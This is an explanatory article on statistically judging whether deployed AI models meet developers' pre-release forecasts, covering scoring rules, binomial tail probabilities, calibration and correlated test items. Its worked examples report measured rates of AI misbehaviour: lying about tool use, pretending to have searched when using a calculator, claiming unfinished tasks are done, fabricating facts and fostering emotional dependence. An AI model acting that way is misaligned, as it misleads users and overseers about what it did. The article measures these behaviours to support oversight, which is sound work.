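# Measuring whether deployed AI systems meet their developers' forecasts

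## What is forecast, and what it is compared with

AI developers test a model before they release it, and some also state in advance what they expect to find, such as its score on a fixed set of exam questions or the share of responses in which it will deceive its user. After release, the developer or an outsider can check how accurate those expectations were. A forecast here is a stated prediction of a measurable quantity that the forecaster fixes before seeing the result. The outcome is the value of the same quantity on the released model.

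Suppose a developer forecasts that its new chatbot will encourage emotional dependence in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and reviewers later examine 100,000 responses and find 20 that do. The model may behave twice as badly as forecast, or the reviewers may have used a looser definition than the developer did, or sampled a companionship app when the developer had office work in mind. Counts this small also vary by chance. If the previous model's rate was 40 per 100,000, the new model is an improvement for users even if the forecast was wrong.

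### The parts of a checkable forecast

Judging whether a deployed system met its developer's forecast requires a record of the quantity forecast, the population of tasks, the measurement procedure, the time window, the stated uncertainty, the date on which the forecaster committed to the forecast, and the baseline, which is a simple rival forecast such as "the same rate as the previous model".

A real study closely resembles the invented case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They did this by replaying past user conversations and having the new model respond. For one kind, which they call emotional reliance, they forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 responses, and the rate after release was 32.1.

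| Part | The forecast for emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Responses that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation, per 100,000 |
| Population | ChatGPT conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, without business, employee, programming-interface or coding-agent traffic, Temporary Chats or conversations with attached files |
| Measurement | Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the last response under a fixed grading prompt |
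| Window | Day 7 to day 21 after release |
| Uncertainty | A single number, with a spread supplied by the scoring rule |
| Baseline | 12.6 per 100,000, the rate of the preceding model, GPT-5.2 |
| Commitment | Registration on 6 March 2026, revised forecasts on 20 April, first look at the outcomes on 21 April |

The denominator is part of the quantity being forecast. If each conversation has ten responses, and no conversation has more than one bad response, then 10 bad responses per 100,000 responses equals 100 affected conversations per 100,000 conversations. The exclusions from the population matter just as much, because results from excluded groups can't show the forecast to be wrong. This forecast excludes business customers, so even many bad responses among them wouldn't count against it.

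A grader, the person or model that labels each response, makes mistakes. If it misses half of all cases both before and after release, its mistakes don't change the ratio of the two rates. But if the developer changes graders between the two measurements, the ratio may reflect little besides that change.

Williams and colleagues found that a single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more during its time in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of that variation. Whatever the cause, someone who chose which fortnight to measure after seeing the data could often decide whether the forecast appeared to be met.

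The baseline shows whether the forecaster's work added anything. For emotional reliance it did not, because repeating the old rate of 12.6 would have come slightly closer to the outcome of 32.1. For lying about the use of tools, another of the 20 behaviours, the old rate was 65.0, the forecast was 198.2 and the outcome was 206.8, so the method predicted a threefold rise that the baseline missed entirely.

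The team committed to its revised forecasts after the model's release but before any member had inspected the outcomes, as a fair test requires. Outsiders have to take the team's word for this, because by then the conversations had already taken place on OpenAI's own service.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The simplest model of the uncertainty is the binomial distribution. NIST's *Binomial Distribution*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the number of successes in n independent experiments, each with two possible results and the same probability p of success. "Success" here means whatever one is counting, misbehaviour included. The average count over many repetitions, and the standard deviation (the typical distance of a count from that average), are

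mean = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

OnlineStatBook's *Binomial Distribution* uses the example of 12 tosses of a fair coin. The mean is 6 heads and the variance is 3, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1.7. A fair coin gives three heads or fewer about 7% of the time, so that result is unusual but no reason to suspect the coin.

With 100,000 responses and a forecast rate of 10 per 100,000, the expected count is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A count of 20 is a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and if the forecast rate were true, a count of 20 or more would occur about once in 290 repetitions. If the reviewers had read only 10,000 responses, they would have expected 1 case. Finding 2 would also be double the forecast rate, but 2 or more would occur about 26% of the time even if the forecast were true,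 so the result would be weak evidence against it. With a million responses, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so a count of 200 could hardly be due to chance.

That calculation treats the forecast as an exact rate, which it seldom is. Suppose the developer based its forecast on 10 bad responses among 100,000 simulated ones. Both numbers are then noisy. If the true rate was the same both times, the 30 bad responses would divide between the two samples like 30 tosses of a fair coin, with 20 or more in the later sample about 5% of the time. That is 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 290 when the forecast is treated as exact, so a forecaster should state an uncertainty along with the number.

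The model assumes that trials are independent and comparable. Trials are independent if, once the success rate is known, knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. They are comparable if they come from the same kind of task and are measured by the same procedure, so that a single rate covers them all. Coin flips satisfy both assumptions. Williams and colleagues apply the model to conversations, treating each sampled item as one trial. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does much the same for test questions, treating them in the basic case as independent draws from a much larger pool.

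Independence can fail in ordinary use. Suppose bad responses arrive in bunches of ten, because a user who gets the chatbot to produce one goes on to get nine more. The forecast of 10 is then a forecast of one bunch, and the outcome of 20 is two bunches. When one bunch is expected, the chance of two or more is again 26%, so the same counts are no longer strong evidence against the forecast.

Forecast and observed rates can stop being comparable even if the model doesn't change, because people may start using it for different things. Suppose the bad behaviour appears in 5 of 100,000 responses about work and 30 of 100,000 responses about personal troubles. If four-fifths of traffic is about work and the rest is about personal troubles, the overall rate is 10 per 100,000. If the share about personal troubles grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 20 per 100,000. The forecast for this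 population was wrong because it missed the change in what people used the chatbot for, but the model still responds to each kind of request as the developer expected.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Much of the talk about models beating or missing expectations runs together three different pairs of numbers.

A developer can forecast a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and compare it with the measured score. If the developer predicts 80 correct answers out of 100 and the model gives 74, the forecast of its benchmark performance was wrong, but this doesn't show what users will experience. Whether the miss could be due to chance depends on which questions the forecast covers. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which concerns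 the wider universe of similar questions. If the forecast is about the wider universe, the binomial standard deviation on this test is 4 points, so a miss of 6 could easily be chance. If it is about these exact 100 questions, the only noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts, so a miss of 6 may be a real error.

A pre-release test result can differ greatly from the rate in production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model. OpenAI tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a collection of real user prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced unsafe responses to 21% of the harassment prompts in that collection, while the rate of harassment in production was 63.4 per 100,000, or about 0.06%, which is roughly 330 times lower. The gap was not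 due to an error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that tests of this type are partly meant to stress the model in situations that are very unlikely to arise in use.

The 21% becomes a forecast only when someone converts it to a production rate. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting, for each behaviour, the relation between test results and production rates in three earlier models, which gave an estimate of 47.6 per 100,000 for harassment. If the estimate is wrong, the conversion may be faulty or the test may track use poorly. Test results and production rates can even move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

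The same caution applies to useful abilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on a NIST draft, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and describes its findings as preliminary. It also mentions a growing body of field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and real-world results for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Such a gap counts as a failed forecast only if somebody had predicted that benchmark and real-world results would match.

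A new model's score can be compared with a trend line drawn through earlier models' scores. If successive models scored 40, 50 and 60 at half-yearly intervals, a straight line gives 70 for the next one, so a score of 75 would be above trend. But if the developer, knowing how much computing power went into the model, had forecast 78, the same score would be below forecast. A departure from the trend may reflect the pace of progress or the choice of line. A different starting point or a curve would have given another expectation, and on a test with a maximum score of 100, any rising straight line eventually predicts impossible scores. The departure is poor evidence about how well the developer understood its own model, because the developer may never have endorsed the line.

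### Why the direction of a miss matters

A common way to report accuracy is the factor error, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. By design, it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In OpenAI's example, if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, estimates of 15 and 6.67 both count as errors of 1.5×. But the two errors can have very different consequences when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. The high estimate may lead to unnecessary delay or restrictions, while the low one may lead to a release that harms more people than the developer expected.

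In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan proposes testing how well developers can predict their models' results. He argues that underestimating what a model can do, or overestimating how safe it is, may be worse than the opposite error, because releasing the model could then do more harm to society. His examples include the ability to help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A higher score on tests of these capabilities is bad news, so "better than forecast" is an awkward way to describe a score above the forecast.

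Overestimating a useful ability does a different kind of harm. A firm that buys a model to process invoices because a forecast was too high loses money and time, but it will usually notice and can switch to something else. The loss falls mostly on the parties to the deal, whereas the victims of a cyberattack had no part in the decision.

A regulator might therefore penalise underestimates of dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, but Chan points out that a developer could then protect itself by always forecasting high, which would make its forecasts uninformative. He suggests judging the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate across many tests. Judging the reasoning could start with a single forecast, but it depends on judges who can tell good reasoning from bad. Detecting consistent overestimation requires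 many forecasts from the same developer.

### Targets, marketing claims and safety thresholds

Several other kinds of published number, including goals, look like forecasts. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook on business forecasting, says firms often confuse the two. A forecast predicts what will happen as accurately as possible from all available information, while a goal is what one would like to happen. Suppose a safety team aims for 5 bad responses per 100,000 but privately expects 10. If 10 appear, the team has missed its goal, but its forecast was exactly right.

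Marketing claims tell buyers what a product is supposedly like now. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The agency alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, so the dispute was largely about which kinds of text the accuracy figure covered. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the product's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence for the claim. That standard is sensible for marketing claims but wrong for forecasts, because a forecaster can have excellent evidence and still be wrong.

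A claim can also take the same form as a forecast, including the units. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* (2024). The Texas attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate. A rate that low is hard to check without knowing what counts as severe, who labelled the summaries and how many they read.

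A safety threshold is a level at which someone has committed to act, by delaying a release, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It is not a prediction. If the developer in the opening example had set its threshold at 50 per 100,000, the outcome of 20 would still have been far above the forecast of 10, but it would not have affected the release. If the threshold had been 15, the forecast would have justified releasing the model, and the outcome would have removed that justification.

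## Scoring a forecast and measuring surprise

Different measures of the gap between a forecast and its outcome can make the same miss look better or worse. For harassment, one of the 20 misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues forecast, the predicted rate was 36.5 per 100,000 responses, the rate after release was 63.4, and the previous model's rate was 56.0. The table applies six measures to these rates, supposing that a grader had labelled 100,000 responses. The last three need a whole number of cases, so they use 63.

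| Measure | How to compute it | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | Outcome minus forecast | 26.9 per 100,000 |
| Factor error | Larger rate divided by smaller | 1.74× |
| Standardised difference | Raw difference divided by the binomial standard deviation | 4.5 |
| Tail probability | Chance of a count at least this high if the forecast rate were true | 1 in 23,000 |
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Minus the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the forecast gave to this exact count | 10.9 |
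| Bayes factor | Probability of the count under one forecast divided by its probability under a rival | 1,750 to 1 in favour of the previous rate |

The raw difference is the natural measure for anyone counting victims, since it gives the number of harassing responses beyond the forecast, here 26.9 per 100,000. But it is hard to judge without knowing the observed rate. The same difference would be a small error for fabricated facts, which occurred 322.3 times per 100,000 responses, and a huge one for extremism, which occurred 4.6 times. The factor error accounts for the rate but doesn't account for the sample size.

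The standardised difference does take account of the sample. If the true rate were 36.5 per 100,000, the standard deviation of the count would be about 6.04, and 26.9 divided by 6.04 is about 4.5. People often convert this number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve, but for rare events the result can be badly wrong. The normal curve puts the chance of so high a count at less than 1 in 200,000, while the binomial distribution gives about 1 in 23,000, because small counts land far above their average more often than a symmetrical curve implies. Computing the tail probability directly is safer.

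Tail probabilities are also easy to misread, and many people treat 1 in 20 as a border between chance and discovery. *Surprise!* (Cole, Edwards and Greenland, 2020) recommends restating them as information, which makes the usual cutoffs look less impressive. The negative base-2 logarithm of a tail probability is the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. That number is 4.3 for a tail probability of 1 in 20 and about 14.5 for the harassment result.

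The probability of the exact count does not by itself measure surprise, because even the most likely count can be improbable. If a forecast implies 1,000 cases in 100,000 responses and exactly 1,000 turn up, the forecast was accurate, even though the chance of that exact number was only 1.3%. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver addressed this by dividing the probability one would expect to see on average by the probability of what happened. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) gives a shortcut for counts of rare events. When the expected count λ is large, the average probability is about 1/(2√(πλ)). Weaver's index is an unremarkable 0.7 for the 1,000 cases and about 2,500 for harassment. The statistician I. J. Good took up the index for several measurements at once in *The Surprise Index for the Multivariate Normal Distribution*, which Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter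 Publications List* dates to 1956.

### Why honest forecasts minimise NLL

A score can reward forecasters for stating something other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. They trace the logarithmic score at least as far back as a 1952 paper by Good. NLL is that score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

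The proof for a single response takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the response will be bad with probability q, but states p. The expected score is

expected NLL = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

and its slope as p changes is

slope = (p − q) / (p × (1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and positive when p is above q. The expected NLL is therefore lowest only at p = q, so forecasters do best by stating the rate they believe.

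Suppose a developer believes that the rate is 20 per 100,000 and publishes 10 to look good. Over 100,000 responses, this raises its expected NLL by about 3.9. Publishing 40 would raise it by about 6.1, so for rare behaviours NLL penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. Chan, by contrast, was concerned that underestimating harm may be the worse mistake. A developer still minimises its expected NLL by publishing the rate it believes, but someone comparing two imperfect forecasts of a harm should know that NLL penalises underestimates a little less.

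Under other popular measures, a different number scores best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) reports that businesses have widely used the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the miss by the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rate is equally likely to turn out to be 10 or 40. Stating the average, 25, gives the lowest expected NLL. But the percentage error would then be 150% if the outcome is 10 and 37.5% if it is 40, for an expected error of 94%. Stating 10 cuts the expected error to 37.5%, so this measure gives the forecaster a reason to state a low number. The expected factor error is lowest at 20. Whoever plans to score a forecast should therefore specify the measure before the forecaster picks a number.

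### Comparing two forecasts of the same behaviour

The largest miss in the study was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast from the simulated deployment was 1.7 per 100,000. The previous model's rate was 11.0, and the observed rate was 35.2.

Write p for the forecast, b for the baseline and q for the outcome, each as a fraction of responses. Subtracting the baseline's NLL from the forecast's gives, per response,

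difference = q × ln(b / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − b) / (1 − p))

The first term covers the bad responses. The baseline gave each of them about 6.47 times the probability that the forecast did, so the term is 0.000352 × ln 6.47, or 6.57 × 10⁻⁴. The second term covers all the other responses. The forecast gave each of them a higher probability than the baseline did, by about 9.3 in 100,000, and they make up nearly all responses, so this term subtracts 0.93 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 5.64 × 10⁻⁴. Williams and colleagues, working from unrounded rates, report 5.70 × 10⁻⁴. A positive difference means that the forecast did worse than the baseline.

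The difference looks small because it is an average over responses, nearly all of which were harmless, as both forecasts predicted. Over 100,000 responses it adds up to about 56. Since NLL is a logarithm, raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives a ratio of probabilities, the Bayes factor, of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of the previous rate.

The previous rate was a poor forecast despite the large Bayes factor in its favor. It gave an expected count of 11.0, and the observed count was about 35, which is 7.3 standard deviations higher. A Bayes factor only shows which of two forecasts did better, and both may be very poor.

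The statistician George Box treated these as separate jobs. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he split a statistical model into a predictive part, which allows criticism of the model, and a part that allows estimation once the model is accepted. Box (1982) granted that Bayesian methods can help to judge the relative plausibility of two or more models, but held that they can't do the most essential part of criticism, which requires checking the data against what the model would produce on repeated sampling. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) held that an analyst should draw conclusions from a model only after such a check has failed to discredit it.

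For AI forecasts, this means asking first whether the outcome was plausible under the forecast, and only then whether the forecast beat its baseline. The calculator hacking forecast failed both tests. The harassment forecast, with the same sample of 100,000, also failed both, but its baseline comfortably passed the first, because a rate of 56.0 per 100,000 would produce 63 or more cases about one time in five.

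### What to do about zero counts

NLL becomes infinite if a forecaster states a rate of exactly zero and one case then occurs, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Accurate forecasts elsewhere cannot offset this penalty. The factor error also fails, since it requires dividing by zero. The infinite penalty is partly justified, because forecasting zero means claiming that the behaviour is impossible. But a developer who finds no cases in 100,000 simulated responses has shown only that the behaviour is rare.

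The usual remedy is to add a small amount to the count. Williams and colleagues use a rule named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. If a sample of N responses contains K cases, the forecast is

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

The correction adds half a bad response and half a good one to the data. In Bayesian terms, the result is the expected rate after seeing the sample, if the prior belief about possible rates is a Beta distribution with both parameters set to one half. With 100,000 responses, a count of 0 becomes a forecast of 0.5 per 100,000 and a count of 50 becomes 50.5, so the correction matters only when cases are few. Laplace smoothing, an older rule, adds a whole response of each kind and would turn the 0 into a 1.

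A smoothed forecast also depends on how many responses the developer checked. A developer who finds no misbehaviour in 10,000 responses forecasts 5 cases per 100,000, ten times the forecast of a developer who finds none in 100,000. The higher forecast comes from the smaller sample, so it is not a warning about the model.

Smoothing also cannot make up for evidence missing from the sample. When Williams and colleagues converted Challenging Prompts results into production rates, they had no unsafe answers on extremism from any of the three earlier models. The calculation uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so it could run only with smoothing. The resulting estimate was 0.1 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

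### Why a forecast needs an interval

For the same forecast error, the standardised difference grows with the square root of the sample size. The harassment miss is 4.5 standard deviations at 100,000 responses and would be 11.8 at 700,000, roughly the number of conversations Williams and colleagues took from GPT-5.4's traffic.

Given enough data, almost any single-number forecast will fail this test. The simulation did well on one of the more common misbehaviours, claiming to have finished a task without doing so. It forecast a rate of 281.2 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 259.1, an overestimate of less than 9% that would be unlikely to change a release decision. But in a sample of 700,000, that error is 3.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 2,000 repetitions.

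An outcome is statistically surprising if chance is a poor explanation for its gap from the forecast, and practically surprising if the gap is big enough to change what someone should do. Williams and colleagues say they care mainly about errors by a large factor, which materially change how much harm to expect, so they use the factor error for most of their descriptions. In a small sample, a gap that matters in practice can go undetected. If a developer forecasts 1 case per 100,000 responses and the true rate is 5 per 100,000, a reviewer who reads 10,000 responses will find no cases 61% of the time, and so will miss a fivefold underestimate of harm.

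A forecaster can avoid failing over trivial errors by stating a range. Suppose the harassment forecast had come with an uncertainty of a factor of two, so that one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln(2), or 0.693. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 18 and 73 per 100,000. The miss on the same scale is ln(63.4 / 36.5), or 0.552. Adding the range alone therefore reduces the miss from 4.5 standard deviations to about 0.8.

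Box's kind of check gives nearly the same answer. We draw a rate at random from the forecaster's stated range, draw a count of bad responses at that rate, and repeat this many times. About 22% of the simulated counts will be 63 or higher, compared with 1 in 23,000 when the forecast is a single rate. A larger sample would barely change the 22%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the forecaster's doubt about the rate.

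Adding the factor-of-two range lowers the NLL for 63 cases from 10.9 to 5.0, because the forecast then gives that count a much higher probability. But if there had been 36 cases, the range would have worsened the score from 2.7 to 4.2. Forecasters should therefore express as much confidence as they have good reason for, since expressing too much or too little tends to worsen their score. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) presents encouraging this as the purpose of such scores, which compare forecasts on their stated uncertainty as well as their single-number predictions.

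A developer may prefer to publish just two endpoints, and Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score for that case. The score is a penalty equal to the interval's width, plus an extra penalty if the outcome falls outside. For a 90% interval, the extra penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint. An interval of 10 to 110 for harassment would score 100, its width. An interval of 30 to 45 would score 15 for its width and 368 for missing the outcome by 18.4, or 383 in all. If the outcome had been 40, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 15 compared with 100.

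All of this assumes that the forecaster states the range in advance, because a forecaster who chose it afterwards could make it wide enough to excuse any miss. Williams and colleagues registered single numbers, so the factor of two here is an illustration and doesn't excuse the miss in their harassment forecast.

### How the choice of score can reverse a verdict

The scores so far each apply to one behaviour at a time, so a developer that publishes 20 forecasts needs a way to combine them. The choice of score can then determine which forecasting method does better. The table below compares the simulation with the previous-rate baseline over all 20 behaviours, using the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues published. The NLL row gives the excess over a perfect forecast, per 100,000 responses.

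| Summary of 20 behaviours | Simulation | Previous rate | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size of the raw difference, per 100,000 | 23.7 | 18.9 | Previous rate |
| Mean excess NLL | 11.7 | 8.5 | Previous rate |
| Mean factor error | 2.60× | 2.05× | Previous rate |
| Geometric mean factor error | 1.75× | 1.80× | Simulation |
| Number of behaviours on which it came closer | 11 | 9 | Simulation |

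The baseline has a lower mean NLL than the simulation because common behaviours dominate that average. For a given factor error, the excess NLL is proportional to how often the behaviour occurs. The model presented fabricated facts 322.3 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2, while the baseline used the previous rate of 267.7, and the baseline's NLL was lower by 9.96 × 10⁻⁴. On extremism, the simulation was off by 3.5× and the baseline by 5.1×, but the simulation's NLL was lower by only 0.136 × 10⁻⁴, about 1/73 of the gap for fabricated facts.

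Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking together account for about 81% of the total absolute difference in NLL. Calculator hacking isn't especially common, but it contributed heavily because its forecast was so inaccurate. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower mean NLL. This shows that one behaviour out of 20 can decide the comparison, though that isn't a reason to exclude it.

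The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the factor errors, so a twofold error counts the same whether the behaviour is common or rare. On that measure, the simulation is slightly ahead. The arithmetic mean of the same errors puts the baseline ahead again, because the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking dominates it. The two means differ only in how much one very large error affects them, so readers need to know which one a reported "average factor error" is.

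I would be wrong to call any one of these the correct summary.

The right score depends on what the forecast is for. NLL suits a developer estimating how many bad responses users will see, because it gives the most weight to common behaviours. It is of little use to a safety team worried about extremism, because extremism is too rare to affect the average much. Neither score accounts for severity, but a developer could multiply each behaviour's NLL by a weight for how much harm that behaviour does. Honest forecasts would still minimise the weighted total, provided the developer fixed the weights before seeing the outcomes.

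Scores from different developers are harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since some things are easier to predict than others. Weather forecasters address this with a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches a reference forecast, and negative for one that is worse. The simulation's skill score on mean NLL is about −0.38 with the previous rate as the reference. Skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so forecasters can sometimes improve their score by reporting something other than their true forecast.

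### Calibration over many forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if outcomes fall inside the stated ranges as often as the forecaster said they would. About nine in ten of a developer's 90% intervals, for example, should contain the outcome. A developer could be well calibrated by always quoting the historical spread of misbehaviour rates, but readers would learn nothing about the new model. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are, and hold that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

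The 20 behaviours illustrate how to check calibration. If every forecast had an uncertainty of a factor of two, about 68% of the outcomes (13 to 14) should fall within a factor of two of the forecast, and about 95% (19) within a factor of 3.9. The actual counts were 15 and 19. This close match is only limited evidence of good calibration, because the factor of two was chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, and all 20 forecasts come from one model and one method, so they are not 20 separate trials of the forecaster.

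All five outcomes outside the factor of two were also higher than forecast, so a developer relying on these ranges would have had only unpleasant surprises. The calculator-hacking miss would still be 4.4 standard deviations, which would happen about once in 160,000 forecasts if the stated range were right, so a range that is about right for ordinary errors can be far too narrow for the occasional very large one.

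A single miss is usually weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes twenty 90% intervals with independent errors has an 88% chance of missing at least once, so critics who look for a miss afterwards will usually find one.

Twenty forecasts are too few to reliably expose moderate overconfidence. Suppose a developer's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time. A reviewer might decide to object after at least five misses out of 20, since a calibrated forecaster would miss that often only about 4% of the time. But the overconfident developer would do so only 37% of the time, so the reviewer would usually miss the overconfidence. With 200 forecasts, the calibrated forecaster should miss about 20 times and the overconfident one about 40, and the reviewer could easily tell them apart.

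## When trials are not independent

The probabilities computed so far assume that the model's responses are independent. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model will answer 70% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, and it scores 64% on a test of 500. If the 500 results are independent, the score is about 2.9 standard errors below the forecast (the standard error is the standard deviation of the score over repeated tests). A gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about 1 in 300 tests. But if the test has 50 passages with 10 questions on each, the same gap may be only 1.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance in about 1 in 8 tests.

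### How results come to depend on each other

A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Errors also tend to cluster among coding tasks from one software repository, and among maths problems made from one template by changing the names and numbers. Repeated answers to a single question are dependent too, because the question is equally hard each time.

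In production traffic, conversations with the same user are not independent. Someone who wants a companion, for example, brings that wish to every conversation. In *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning* (*LearnLM*, 2024), each participant played a learner in several conversations with each AI tutor, so the team used a hierarchical model (explained below) to avoid overstating its certainty. Williams and colleagues couldn't easily model their ChatGPT data by user, because an automatic process had removed account identifiers to protect privacy. Dependence between a user's conversations matters less when analysts sample a small share of traffic. If they take one response in a thousand, a user who received ten bad responses will almost never have two of them in the sample.

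Otherwise unrelated results can be correlated because the same grader scored them. Williams and colleagues used one model to label all 20 behaviours. If that model labels too many responses as deceptive, it will inflate the measured rates of lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming unfinished work is complete.

### The design effect

Suppose that each result has variance v, that any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, and that different groups are independent. The total for a group of m results has m variance terms, plus m × (m − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρ × v. So

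variance of a group's total = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the results were independent, the variance of a group's total would be m × v. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, called the design effect, which statisticians developed for surveys that interview several people in each household or village. If all groups are the same size, the design effect also multiplies the variance of the overall score. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

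With 10 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 135 independent ones. If the forecast of 70% is right, the standard error under independence is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. Multiplying by √3.7 to adjust for the correlation gives 3.94 points. The miss of 6 points is 2.9 standard errors under independence and 1.5 after the adjustment.

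A correlation of 0.3 means that the model's success rate varies between passages with a standard deviation of about 25 points, so adding questions about the same passages helps little. Twenty questions per passage would raise the effective sample size from 135 to 149, and no number of questions could raise it above 50 / 0.3, or 167. Adding another 50 passages with 10 questions each would double it from 135 to 270.

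Groups in production traffic are rarely equal in size, and a single large one can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For unequal groups, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of results. Suppose 900 users contribute one conversation each and one user contributes 100. Then m is 10.9, and with a correlation of 0.3 the 1,000 conversations provide about as much information as 250 independent ones.

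The formula also applies when a system answers each question several times. Miller considers questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which implies a correlation of 1/3 between two answers to the same question. Ten answers to each of 100 questions then give as much information as 250 independent answers, and more answers to the same questions could never raise that number above 300.

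### When the questions themselves are the target

Grouping by passage matters here because the forecast is about reading comprehension in general. If the forecast covered only these 500 questions, the difficulty of the passages would be fixed.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. The spread of scores across reruns of a test measures only prediction noise. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 questions right. Every rerun will give 50, but on fresh sets of 100 questions the score would have a standard deviation of 5. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

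Answers can also be dependent when the set of questions is fixed. A model uses separate random numbers to answer each question, but all its answers depend on the same random numbers used in training. If a developer forecasts a score before training the model, an unlucky training run may lower the results on many questions together. The design effect for passages doesn't include this dependence.

### How strong the dependence is in real tests

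Miller measured the effect of grouping on three tests using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM factor implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the value in the example. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

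Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect by repeatedly drawing small tests from larger pools. One pool was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates, which Qiu gave to a small open model. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.65 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from 10. A developer who missed a forecast by 9 points on the 10-template test would have no good reason to think the forecast was wrong.

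Dependence was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. Qiu used public results from earlier systems to estimate a typical correlation of 0.037 between tasks from the same repository. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, because so many tasks came from each repository.

The textbook formula was off by 13–21% on GSM-Symbolic. It predicted that using 10 templates would make the standard deviation 2.77 times as large as using 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template tests each included much of the template pool, so their scores varied less than the formula predicts. Correcting for this raises the predicted ratio to 3.49. The correction is right for a forecast about that particular pool, but the uncorrected factor of about 2.8 is the better guide for a forecast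 about all problems of the kind.

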